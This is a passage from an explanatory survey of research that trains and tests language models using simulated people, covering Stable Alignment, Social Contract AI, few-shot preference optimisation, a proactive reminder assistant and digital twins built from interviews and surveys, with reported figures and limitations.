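The agents answer questions using a procedure called Back-Scatter. An agent receives a question, looks up its answer to the most similar question it has seen, and drafts a consistent response. Some of the other agents rate the draft from 1 to 7 on how well it fits shared social values and on how much they would like to keep talking to its author, and they explain their ratings. The first agent revises its draft to earn better ratings and stores the new version, which guides its later answers. ChatGPT acts as an observer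 without memory and rates the answers before and after revision. The simulation ends when the product of the two average ratings stops rising.

These records provided 169,000 training examples for three stages. In the imitation stage, the small model learns to prefer the best-rated of several answers to a question. In the self-critic stage, it learns to write the kind of feedback the agents gave one another. In the realignment stage, it learns to criticise a bad answer to a question and write a better one.

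The imitation and realignment stages minimise

*L*(best) + *λ* Σ max(0, *L*(best) − *L*(*i*) + *M*·(*r*(best) − *r*(*i*))),

where the sum is over the lower-rated answers. *L* is low for answers that the model finds likely, *r* is the rating, and *M* and *λ* are constants. If the best answer has a rating of 7 and another has a 3, training pushes them apart until *L* is higher for the worse answer by at least 4*M*. For an answer rated 6, a difference of *M* is enough. The model therefore works hardest to unlearn the worst answers. Liu and colleagues recommend setting *λ* to 0.2 and using three low-rated answers for each best one.

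The Stable Alignment team started from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. Training took about ten hours on eight graphics processors. In the table, "best rival" is the highest score among the other training methods that used the same SANDBOX data.

| Benchmark | Task | Alpaca | Best rival | Stable Alignment | ChatGPT |
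|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Answer 200 questions helpfully, honestly and harmlessly | 5.49 | 6.54 | 7.35 | 7.72 |
| HH-Adversarial | The same, with a bad answer added to each question | 2.52 | 6.24 | 8.23 | 8.43 |
| Moral Stories | Choose the moral action in a situation | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| MIC | Choose replies that follow moral rules of thumb | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| ETHICS (deontology) | Choose responses that respect duties | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
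| TruthfulQA | Choose the truth over misinformation | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Humans rated the answers to the two HH sets from 1 to 10. The other four benchmarks measured the share of questions on which the model favoured the correct option. In a separate survey, 206 people in the United States rated answers on a seven-point scale. They gave Stable Alignment 5.52 for harmlessness, close to ChatGPT's 5.69, while Alpaca with ordinary training on the good SANDBOX answers got 4.25. They also rated Stable Alignment more engaging than ChatGPT (4.68 against 4.15).

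The gains therefore also appeared when people rated the answers, with no language model grading its own work. But the raters read only finished answers and never talked to the model. When comparing pairs of answers, they also used almost the same definition of social alignment as the simulated agents, which covered harmlessness, lack of bias, honesty and helpfulness. Agreement between the raters and the agents shows that language models can apply the researchers' definition roughly as people do, but not that the simulated agents worked out on their own what people value.

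The most impressive result is the rise from 2.52 to 8.23 on HH-Adversarial. This benchmark attaches a bad answer to each question, and the realignment stage trains the model on questions with bad answers attached. Without that stage the score was 6.59, so much of the method's lead comes from practice on this form of attack. The method may well be less effective against other forms.

### What the society added

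Liu and colleagues also trained a model on data from a simulation with a single agent, which had no peers to learn from. The comparison showed that discussion among peers added little on ordinary questions but much more on toxic prompts. On HH, Alpaca started at 5.49, the single-agent version scored 7.22 and the full-society version scored 7.35, so the single agent provided about 93% of the improvement. On a test of resistance to toxic prompts, where higher scores are better, the corresponding scores were 10.6, 11.5 and 13.7, and the single agent provided only 29%. With the newer LLaMA-2 as the starting point, the shares were 91% and 39%.

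None of this feedback came from people. The information about humans came from the questions, the researchers' instructions, and the text and ratings on which the large models had trained. The simulation could add no new facts about humans, for the reason given earlier, but it could turn what the large models had learned into good training data for a small one. The results with Google's PaLM 2 fit this reading. The medium-sized version's score on HH rose from 6.21 to 7.49, while the large version's rose only from 7.33 to 7.55.

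The simulation also contained very little information about incentives. The prompt for a draft answer gave an agent a number from 1 to 100 and its own past answers, but no job, budget or boss. Its peers lost nothing if its advice was bad and only said whether they approved, so the small model learned which answers win approval. In the purchasing example, it might learn that an email threatening the manager sounds wrong, but not that she will stop answering if someone writes to her boss. Liu and colleagues suggest longer conversations as a next step, so that a model can find out why someone is asking before it refuses. They also warn that their agents may reflect mainstream opinion, and that the method treats social norms as fixed.

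Stable Alignment dates from when ChatGPT was the standard to match. Later work gave the simulated people more to do. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024), Pang, Tang and colleagues had a model play everyone its answer might affect, then revise the answer in light of the consequences. In *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), Wang, Yu and colleagues gave agents social goals to pursue in conversation and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the exchanges that GPT-4 rated highly. GPT-4 rated the trained model about as highly as itself for achieving its goals. Human raters rated it less highly, and Wang and colleagues concluded that language models overestimate agents trained specifically for social interaction.

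## Inferring a person's preferences from a few exchanges

An assistant that serves particular people has to infer what each of them wants, usually from little evidence. The model trained with Stable Alignment did not face this problem, because the simulated society whose discussions it learned from judged every answer by the same standard. Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in *Social Contract AI*, using a very simple game in which each of two players makes one decision.

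### Learning a norm from offers

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; otherwise, both get nothing.

GPT-4 played every part. Each simulated player followed a fixed instruction to be selfish, fair or altruistic when making offers. Selfish players kept almost everything and altruistic players gave almost everything away. Players with the same instruction behaved identically because Fränken and colleagues had switched off the model's randomness.

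The assistant had to discover the instruction from the games. It consisted of two instances of the language model. One played the games, guided only by a short written principle such as "Always prioritize the well-being of others over your own", and had no memory of earlier games. After each round, the other read the transcripts of ten games, eight between simulated players and two between a player and the assistant, and rewrote the principle so that the playing instance would behave more like the players. Its prompt asked for a principle general enough to apply whatever the players were dividing. Fränken and colleagues did 20 runs of five rounds for each setting. The language model itself never changed, so everything the assistant learned was in the wording of the principle.

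After one rewrite, the assistant's offers closely matched the players' offers. The assistant learned more slowly when eight of the ten games were between two copies of itself, because those games contained no evidence about the players.

The assistant did worse with mixed groups. When 80% of the players were selfish and 20% were altruistic, about 80% of the runs ended with a selfish principle and about 20% with an altruistic one. Each run settled on one norm, so in the altruistic runs the assistant behaved like only a fifth of the group. Players' manners also misled it. Some altruistic players insulted the responder while giving everything away, and after five rounds the assistant's offers still didn't fully match theirs. The assistant was similarly slow to learn from selfish players who flattered the responder. Real negotiators often combine manners and offers like this; a purchasing manager,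 for example, may be curt because she is about to concede.

The principle also did not carry over to new goods. Fränken and colleagues let the assistant learn from selfish players who were dividing dollars, then asked it to divide grams of medicine. Its offers were no longer reliably selfish and depended heavily on a default attitude that the researchers had written into the assistant and arbitrarily set to altruistic. Amounts far larger than those in training had a similar effect. In one pair of examples, the assistant kept 40 of 48 dollars but gave away 22 of 33 litres of baby formula, explaining that infants needed it.

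This may not have been a mistake. The games with dollars fit both "keep as much as you can" and "keep as much money as you can", and many people who bargain hard over money would give medicine away. The transcripts couldn't show which principle the players followed, so the assistant relied on what it already assumed.

### What an offer of half can mean

The same problem arises when the choice involves only money. Suppose a proposer has $10 and offers $5, and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. She may believe an even split is fair. Or she may want as much as she can get but fear a refusal. If she thinks the responder would certainly accept $5 but would accept $3 only 60% of the time, offering $3 earns her $4.20 on average and offering $5 earns her $5. Or she may divide everything in half out of habit.

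Changing the game seems to help distinguish a proposer's possible motives. If the responder loses the right to refuse, a proposer who only feared refusal should keep everything. A proposer who cares about fairness might keep more if the responder is much richer than she is, while one who acts from habit would still offer half. But these tests rely on the proposer planning sensibly. If she keeps everything when the responder can't refuse, she might be selfish, or she might be generous but forget about the other player when nothing forces her to think about him.

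The proof by Armstrong and Mindermann covers even an observer who knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Let *R* be her reward function, which describes what she wants, and let *p* be her planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is then

*π* = *p*(*R*).

The observer knows the policy *π* and looks for a planner *p* and a reward function *R* that together produce it. Every *R* is compatible with *π*, because there is always a planner that ignores *R* and outputs *π*. So the proposer may want nothing and offer half by reflex, she may want only to do what she does and succeed perfectly, or she may want to avoid doing it and choose the worst action every time.

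A preference for simple explanations favours these silly ones over sensible ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce *π*, so none can be much shorter than *π* itself. The silly explanations consist of *π* and a line or two of code, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation, such as that she likes fairness but overestimates how often people refuse, needs extra code to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

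It can't even settle whether she wants something or its opposite. For any planner *p*, define a perverse planner −*p* that treats every reward as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*.

Every sensible account of the proposer therefore has a counterpart of about the same length in which she wants the opposite and plans against her own wishes. An assistant that believed the counterpart would work against her. The argument assumes that length is measured in a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language that makes the sensible account the shortest, but they would already need to know that account to do so.

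An observer needs extra assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A common one is noisy rationality, in which people choose each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its value, so they usually pick good options but sometimes make mistakes. This works if the mistakes are random. But if a manager always underestimates how long finance takes to approve an order, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she likes late deliveries. Some researchers therefore include specific biases in their models, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer the bias and the preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they already share such assumptions.

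In Social Contract AI, the researchers told the assistant in its prompt that the players were acting on a principle, which was true because they had given the players one. The assistant's other assumption, about how people usually interpret a mean or generous offer, came from GPT-4's training text. Real people may not be acting on a principle, and the usual interpretation of their offers can be misleading.

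### Learning to learn a person's taste

For many purposes an assistant does not need to know a person's motives, because it only has to predict which answer they would choose. In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do this from a few examples.

Developers usually train language models on choices between pairs of answers, pooled over many people, which gives a single estimate of what people like. If half of them want short answers and half want long ones, the pooled choices cancel out, and the model learns nothing about length that would help either half. FSPO instead uses meta-learning and treats each user as a separate learning problem.

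Each training step starts with one simulated user. The program draws a few pairs of answers that the user has already judged and puts them in the model's prompt. It then adds a new question with two answers, and training adjusts the model to favour the one this user chose. The next step does the same with another user. Let *x* be the whole prompt, *y*₁ the answer the user chose and *y*₂ the one they rejected. Let *π* be the model in training and *π*₀ a fixed copy from before this stage. Training minimises the average over users of

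(*h* − 1/(2*β*))², where *h* = log[*π*(*y*₁ | *x*)/*π*₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] − log[*π*(*y*₂ | *x*)/*π*₀(*y*₂ | *x*)].

Here *h* measures how much training has increased the likelihood of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the constant *β* sets the target for *h*. The loss is zero when *h* reaches that target, 1/(2*β*), so training then stops pushing the two answers apart. Different users choose different answers to the same question, so the model can't reach a low loss for all of them unless it uses the examples in the prompt.

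After training, the model can serve a new user without further changes to its weights. The user judges a few pairs, and the judgements go into the prompt. Singh and colleagues describe *N* such judgements as an *N*-bit portrait of the user.

### A million invented preferences

This training needs many users who have each judged many pairs. Singh and colleagues knew of no suitable public dataset, so they had language models invent both the users and their judgements. The models generated 1.378 million preferences, about 994,000 for training and development and the rest for testing. The data covered three domains. In the first, each user wanted reviews that were either positive or negative, and either long or short. In the second, users wanted explanations suited to their education. The third, Roleplay, contained everyday questions from 1,500 invented people, 30 for each combination of age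 group, region and gender.

For Roleplay, GPT-4o wrote questions that anyone might ask and others that only some people would, such as older people asking about retirement. A model then listed several viewpoints on each question and wrote an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, one viewpoint might favour an online video and another a recipe book or a class. A model given a description of a user then chose the better answer from each pair on that user's behalf. It judged each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and Singh and colleagues threw out pairs where it chose different answers.

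They argue that the simulated users had to be both diverse and self-consistent, because otherwise the model would learn to ignore the examples in its prompt. If all users liked the same answers, the model could memorise the popular answer to each question. Making a single model's output more random lowered the average similarity between answers to the same question only from 0.96 to 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning. Having several models write from different viewpoints lowered it to 0.71.

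The first descriptions were too short for the labelling model to judge consistently. If a description didn't mention food, the model might choose a vegan cake for someone in one pair and a steakhouse in another, and such choices don't help to predict the next one. So whenever a description left a choice open, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description that would lead to the same choice in future. It then judged all the pairs again using the completed descriptions. The average entropy of the judgements, a measure of their unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. This is like going from a user who picks the same answer 66% of the time to one who does so 97% of the time.

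The random details also made the users less stereotyped, since a 53-year-old could have almost any taste. But the details may have separated tastes that go together in real people, and knowing which reactions go together is what reduced the number of questions needed in the 19-question calculation. Singh and colleagues limited this risk by measuring how often users disagreed and regenerating the data when they disagreed too much, so that what the model learned from one user would help with others.

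It is less clear how much diversity and consistency each contributed to the final result. Singh and colleagues varied the amount of data and the number of examples in the prompt, but did not report training a model on less diverse or less consistent users for comparison.

### One user, from first choice to answer

One simulated user who did not appear in the training data was a 53-year-old woman in North America who writes a popular travel blog. She likes spontaneous adventures, cares about her long-term finances and enjoys dark humour. The model received only pairs of answers and her choices between them, without this description.

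Before the user made her first choice, the model could only write what suits people in general. Each choice then narrowed down what she might like. The answers she chose included one about Sylvia Plath's poetry, one that suggested telling stories when speaking in public, and one that proposed house swapping or volunteering instead of an ordinary holiday.

This version of FSPO writes a description of the user before it answers. From one user's choices, it wrote that she values human connection, nature and personal growth above technology and possessions. When she then asked for good volunteering opportunities, the model first mentioned these values, then recommended community gardens, nature reserves, environmental education, animal shelters and neighbourhood events.

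Singh and colleagues consider the description a good match. It correctly identified that she seeks out experiences and tries to choose responsibly. But it left out her travelling and writing, and her true description contains little about nature. As a travel blogger, she might have preferred to volunteer abroad, but almost everything in the answer was local.

The model learned to write descriptions through training that compared pairs of its attempts and favoured the one closer to the user's true description. This is possible only with simulated users, because real people have no true description to compare against.

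### How FSPO did with simulated and real users

Singh and colleagues used FSPO to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. They first gave GPT-4o the simulated user's true description and had it compare the trained model's answers with the original's. The trained model won 87% of the comparisons on average across the three domains. The table gives the results for Roleplay, where both the users and the questions were new to the model.

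| Method | Information about the user | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 50.0% (by definition) |
| Original model with examples in the prompt | Choices | 63.2% |
| Training to write the chosen answers | Choices | 62.8% |
| Variational preference learning, an earlier method | Choices | 67.3% |
| Preference training pooled over all users | None | 72.4% |
| FSPO | Choices | 82.6% |
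| FSPO with a written description | Choices | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true description | Everything | 90.9% |

With the written description, FSPO did almost as well as a model given the true one. But pooled training, which used no information about the individual user, won 72.4% of the time, so about two thirds of plain FSPO's gain over the original model could come from answers that are better for everyone. FSPO's win rate rose with the number of examples, from 65.7% with one to 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. It did no better than pooled training with four examples or fewer, so the advantage of personalising answers appeared only somewhere between four and eight.

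For the human study, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The group was evenly split by gender and continent, two of the traits used to create the simulated users. Each person first judged nine pairs of answers. They then chose between a personalised answer and one from a rival model for each of 11 new questions. Nine choices between two answers have only 512 possible outcomes, so the researchers could prepare the personalised answers in advance. They also matched the answers for length, format and number of viewpoints, so that people wouldn't just choose the longer one.

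Participants preferred FSPO to the original model 68.2% of the time, and to a model trained to write the chosen answers 72.3% of the time. The reported human win rate of 70% is roughly the average of the two. The questions were about everyday recommendations. Singh and colleagues deliberately left out politics and values, where an assistant that adapts to its user could reinforce the user's biases.

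The 87% and 70% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first averages three domains and the second averages two baselines. In the Roleplay domain, the win rate against the original model fell from 82.6% with simulated users to 68.2% with real ones. Some of this drop was to be expected, since GPT-4o had helped create the simulated users and then judged the answers for them.

The human result is still good evidence that training on simulated users can improve answers for real people, but it is weaker evidence that the model had learned what each person wanted. Participants never compared FSPO's answers with those from pooled training, the strongest baseline without personal information, or with answers that FSPO had personalised for someone else. Either comparison would have shown how much the nine choices contributed.

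In a separate test on PRISM, a dataset of choices made by real people, FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. This supports treating each user as a separate learning problem, but nobody judged the answers the model would have written.

### An assistant that decides when to speak

Unlike FSPO, which only answers questions, the assistant built by Xuan and colleagues has to decide before every reminder whether its user wants to hear from it.

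The 1,000 simulated people came from a collection based on US census statistics, and GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each. At moments when an assistant might speak, it proposed something, and the simulated person said whether this was welcome, why, and what they would rather have heard. This produced about 100,000 training examples, each labelled with the kinds of preference involved: timing, priorities, control over actions, style of communication, or adapting to circumstances. One simulated father, for example, wanted no interruptions during his morning routine. He preferred a brief message near the end of it saying that his son's football practice had moved.

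The simulated weeks were plausible but skewed towards work, which made up 24.0% of activities, compared with 6.5% for similar Americans in a national time-use survey. Five human raters checked 600 examples, and 67.4% of their ratings were "usable", 24.9% "borderline" and 7.7% "unusable". Of the six qualities they rated, diversity got the lowest score.

In the first stage, a small Llama model learned to recognise which kinds of preference mattered in a situation and to write a suitable message. Its decisions about when to speak matched simulated users' wishes 82% of the time, compared with 39% for a model that had learned only to write messages and 14% for the untrained model.

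The second stage adapts the assistant to a real person without changing its weights. After each message, the user can accept, reject or ignore it, rate it and write a comment. Suppose someone rejects a long reminder and writes that one sentence would be enough. The system runs both the reminder and the comment through the model and records its activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text. For each kind of preference *k*, it keeps the average activations for rejected messages, *μ*ₖ⁻, and for comments about what the user wanted instead, *μ*ₖ⁺. When the model writes its next message, the system changes its activations from *a* to

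*a* + Σ *α*ₖ(*μ*ₖ⁺ − *μ*ₖ⁻),

where *αₖ* sets the strength of each adjustment. Repeated complaints of the same kind increase the strength, and it fades if they stop. The method stores so little for each user that it can run on a phone.

Most of the benefit in simulation came from the first stage. Over the full set of simulated interactions, adapting to the individual raised agreement on timing in unfamiliar activities by 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 20 points. The simulated users' ratings of the messages didn't improve. Increasing the number of personas from 10 to 100 helped a lot, but going from 100 to 1,000 brought no further gain, possibly because the extra personas repeated preferences already found in the first 100.

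The scores also depended heavily on which model simulated the users. Agreement on timing was 88% with GPT-4.1, which had also helped create the training data. It fell to 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1 70B. The assistant had therefore partly learned GPT-4.1's portrayal of when people want to be interrupted.

### What 34 people thought of it

The human evaluation had two parts, with the same 34 people and short illustrated stories about everyday situations in each. In the first, participants each compared ten pairs of messages, and overall they chose the personalised assistant's message over an ordinary one 62% of the time. But the assistant had personalised those messages for simulated people whom the participants knew nothing about. The result suggests that its messages were somewhat better in general, but can't show that it had learned what any participant wanted.

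The second part did test adaptation. Participants went through ten interactions, rated each message for timing, intrusiveness, usefulness, relevance and respect for their control, and could add comments. The assistant adapted after every interaction for about a third of participants, never for another third, and only on alternate turns for the rest. The researchers described the versions as different assistant personalities, so that participants wouldn't know which one was supposed to improve.

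Afterwards, the adaptive assistant's users rated it higher on average than the fixed assistant's users rated theirs for improvement, adaptation, trust, comfort and overall satisfaction. Ratings for the mixed version generally fell in between, and several people could tell which of its turns reflected their feedback. Because each group had only about 11 people, Xuan and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive.

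Each real participant gave ten rounds of feedback, or 50 ratings and up to ten comments. Participants often said that the assistant had adjusted quickly, but the study didn't compare shorter and longer periods of feedback, so the minimum amount needed is unknown. FSPO needed nine choices from each person, which is a similar amount of effort, while researchers who model named individuals from long interviews start with far more information. The ten rounds also concerned imagined days. In real life, the same person might be tired, busy or with other people, and might not bother to give a rating at all.

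Silence is especially hard to interpret. The assistant treats an ignored suggestion as a rejected one, which is an assumption about motive of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The assumption will sometimes be wrong, since Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people may also ignore a suggestion because they are distracted or because it isn't urgent. If a purchasing manager ignores a delivery reminder because she is on the phone to the supplier, the assistant will learn to stop sending them. It could ask her why she didn't respond, but that would interrupt her again.

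## Simulating a particular person from interviews, surveys and past messages

FSPO and the assistant built by Xuan and colleagues learned what a person likes, which is enough to choose an answer or time a reminder. To practise on a particular purchasing manager, the selling agent needs a model that produces her side of the exchange, which researchers call a digital twin. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a twin draws on one individual's real responses and has to answer new questions as that person would. No data captures a person completely, so every twin loses something, but the agent needs one that keeps whatever sets this manager apart from other managers.

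### A two-hour interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built simulated twins of 1,052 adults in the United States. Each person first talked for about two hours to an AI interviewer, which followed a script that sociologists had written for another project. The interview began with the person's life story and later covered subjects such as race and policing. After each reply, the interviewer used a language model to choose between moving on and a follow-up question. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child, for example, the follow-up might be about which trails they remembered. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

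Whenever the researchers asked a twin something, a program put the person's whole transcript into the prompt of a language model, GPT-4o, and told the model to imitate that person. The model was used without further training. In experiments with several steps, the program also added a short record of what the twin had already seen and done.

The people and their twins then took the same tests: 177 questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances), a 44-item personality questionnaire, five economic games with real money, and five published experiments. Two weeks later, the people took all the tests again.

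### Dividing by a person's own consistency

The twins matched their person's answer on 68.85% of the survey questions. The people themselves repeated only 81.25% of their answers after two weeks. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and call the result normalised accuracy:

0.6885 / 0.8125 ≈ 0.85.

The division allows for answers that change for reasons a twin could not know. A manager may say today that she has some confidence in banks and two weeks later that she has hardly any. If her twin gets that question wrong, the cause may be the question or her mood rather than the twin.

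Random guessing would already score 0.33, and twins that had only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that the twin has captured 85% of the person. The interview raised the score about half of the way from 0.71 to the level of the person's own consistency.

Normalised accuracy can exceed 1. Suppose a manager answers yes to a question nine times out of ten, at random. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A twin that always answers yes is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10.

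Much of the interview turned out to be unnecessary. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the twins still scored 0.79.

### New questions for the same people

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) presents a public dataset for building twins from survey answers. It covers 2,058 Americans, who spent an average of 2.4 hours answering 500 questions about their background, personality, mental abilities and economic preferences. Its twins did about as well as those built from interviews, with an accuracy of 72%, or 88% after normalisation. But both projects tested their twins on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the language models' training text.

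Peng, Gui, Toubia and colleagues (2025) therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes towards hiring algorithms and the intention to share misinformation. GPT-4.1 acted as each person's digital twin, with all of that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
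|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model, nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model, 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Language model, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 0.83. The correlation is calculated across people, separately for each outcome. It is high if the people who gave higher answers also have twins that gave higher answers.

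Predictions based on the 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than those based on 14 demographic facts. The answers raised the correlation by about a third, but only to a level that Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. Other models and settings didn't help much, and the best combination reached a correlation of 0.23. Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on the choices of more than 60,000 participants in psychological experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1.

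A twin can be accurate on average and still miss everything that distinguishes one person from another. Suppose four managers rate how much a letter to their boss would bother them, from 1 to 7, and answer 4, 5, 5 and 6. A twin that answers 5 for all of them is wrong by half a point on average, on a scale that spans 6 points, so its accuracy is 0.92. A company writing one standard letter to all four could use this twin, but the selling agent couldn't use it to tell which manager would mind most.

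Richer data can also help twins rank people correctly without making their answers more accurate. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics, who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from richer data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the richer twins put the two people in the right order. The agent could use them to decide which of two managers to approach first, but it would still misjudge how each of them feels.

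### When personal data help

In a revised version of their study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues rebuilt their twins with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 survey questions that had nearly the same wording as interview questions. Demographic twins matched 60.4% of people's answers, twins with an interview matched 69.4%, and twins with both an interview and survey answers matched 72.8%. When asked again, people repeated 79.5% of their own answers. By the time of this revision, three of the researchers had co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

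Personal data therefore helped a great deal here and hardly at all in the accuracy results of Peng and colleagues. This may be because the test questions here were closer to the data. For 41% of the survey questions, the person had stated or implied their answer in the interview. For example, someone who says they have lived on disability benefits for 17 years implies that they have no supervisor at work. People's earlier answers covered the questions in the 19 new studies less directly. The newer model is probably not the reason for the difference, since GPT-4o had gained about as much from the interviews.

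The selling agent's questions are more like those in the new studies. Even in a two-hour interview about her life, a manager would probably not explain what she does when a supplier bypasses her and goes to her boss.

### Too little variation

Twins also differ from one another less than people do. In the mega-study, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the answer the language model gave with no personal information than to the person's own answer.

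Richer data and a newer model reduced this problem in the revised study by Park and colleagues. Demographic twins had 70% of the spread of real answers, and twins with interviews and surveys had 87%. The richer twins' answers matched their person's 73% of the time and the uninformed model's 64% of the time. But their attitudes still followed political ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 for real people. A conservative manager's twin would therefore hold conservative views on too many issues.

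A good predictor normally loses some variation, because when it is unsure what someone will answer, it does best by always giving the most likely answer. An ordinary statistical classifier that Park and colleagues trained for comparison had a spread of 85%. An agent practising with a simulated person also needs to encounter the less likely responses. If the manager accepts late deliveries calmly 70% of the time and is furious otherwise, the best single prediction is that she will be calm, but an agent that has only met her calm will be unprepared for the other 30%.

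The twins were also too consistent from one run to the next. When the researchers ran the interview-based twins of 200 participants a second time, the twins repeated 96% of their survey answers and 89% of their choices in the games. After two weeks, the participants themselves repeated 80% of their survey answers and 53% of their choices in the games.

### From past messages to beliefs and goals

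A supplier can't expect its customer to sit through a two-hour interview, but it does have her emails. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a simulator to match the state behind each message rather than reproduce the message itself. It divides that state into belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication. A simulator that concentrates on wording may learn the wrong similarities, because two refusals can have no words in common, while "we can't sign" and "we can't sign yet" differ by one word and call for different replies.

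On the news part of the benchmark, HumanLM averaged 12.7 across the six kinds of state. The best alternative, which used reinforcement learning and reasoned before answering, averaged 11.3. An untrained model scored 8.9, and ordinary fine-tuning on responses lowered the score to 6.2. That drop supports the idea that learning to imitate people's words can make a model worse at representing what they think.

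The results for emails are less encouraging for a seller. HumanLM scored 42.9 for emotion and 39.8 for belief but only 12.7 for goals, the part of the state closest to incentives. Goals may simply be harder to score, because any "correct" goal must itself be inferred from behaviour, which raises the difficulties that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Matching these states also doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour in a conversation, and HumanLM scored low when researchers tested it as a simulated customer.

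### Games with real money

The economic games are the most relevant of the tests that Park and colleagues ran, because participants knew that one of the five games would determine a bonus of up to $10. A manager's decisions similarly affect her budget and her performance review, whereas survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them.

The researchers calculated the original correlation of 0.66 between people's choices and their twins' for each person across the five games, rather than for each game across people. A correlation calculated this way can be high even if the twins miss how people differ. Suppose one manager rates the importance of price, delivery and small talk at 9, 7 and 2 out of 10, and another rates them at 7, 9 and 1. If both managers' twins answer 8, 8 and 1.5, the correlation is 0.96 for the first manager and 0.97 for the second. The twins correctly show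 that both managers care little about small talk, but not which of them would pay more for faster delivery.

In the revised study, Park and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each game, which shows whether the twins of generous people are more generous than other twins.

| Game | The player's decision | Demographic twins | Interview twins | Same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
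| Dictator game | How much of $5 to give to a stranger | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Trust game, first player | How much of $3 to send, knowing it will triple | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Trust game, second player | How much of the tripled money to return | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Public goods game | How much of $4 to put in a pot that doubles and is shared by four | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate with a stranger | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

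The interview twins average 0.11, compared with 0.44 for the people's own second attempt. Correcting for inconsistency in both people and twins raises the 0.11 only to 0.19. One earlier choice in the same game therefore predicts what someone will do far better than a two-hour interview about their life. This fits the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, in which two earlier choices predicted people's choices as well as their written instructions did. For the selling agent, a few records of what the manager did when a supplier raised its prices may be more useful than a long account of her values.

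The size of the errors shows the same weakness. Interview twins' predictions of people's choices were off by an average of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. A model fine-tuned on other participants' choices, as well as on interviews and surveys, lowered the error to 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

The twins also carried over the language model's default behaviour. In the trust game, the model sent half its money when it had no personal information, and twins with both interviews and surveys sent 52%, while people sent 68%. Sending more was also more profitable, because second players returned 47% of the tripled money on average, so each dollar sent brought back 3 × 0.47 = $1.41. In the prisoner's dilemma, richer personal data did correct the default. The model always cooperated when it had no personal information,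 and twins with only demographic data cooperated 98% of the time, but twins with richer data cooperated 70% of the time, close to the 64% for people.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. No interviewee said how they would play the economic games, and a language model found grounds for inferring this in only 5.5% of cases.

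### Answers, reactions and time

Most of these tests check whether a simulation can predict what someone would answer. A selling agent needs to know how the manager would react to its actions. The five published experiments come closer to this because they vary the situation and measure the effect. In one, people predicted how upset they would be to miss out on a bonus when either a coin flip or another person's choice had decided it.

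In the original study, the twins reproduced the four effects seen in people but greatly exaggerated them. In the revised study, the coin flip made a difference of 0.37 standard deviations for people and 2.71 for twins with interviews and surveys. Across the five experiments, the median exaggeration for these twins was 4.9 times. An agent that practised on them might learn that a fair-looking procedure will calm almost any customer, and would then rely on it far too much. The twins also differed between groups, such as men and women, in ways that the people did not, though a larger sample might confirm some of these differences.

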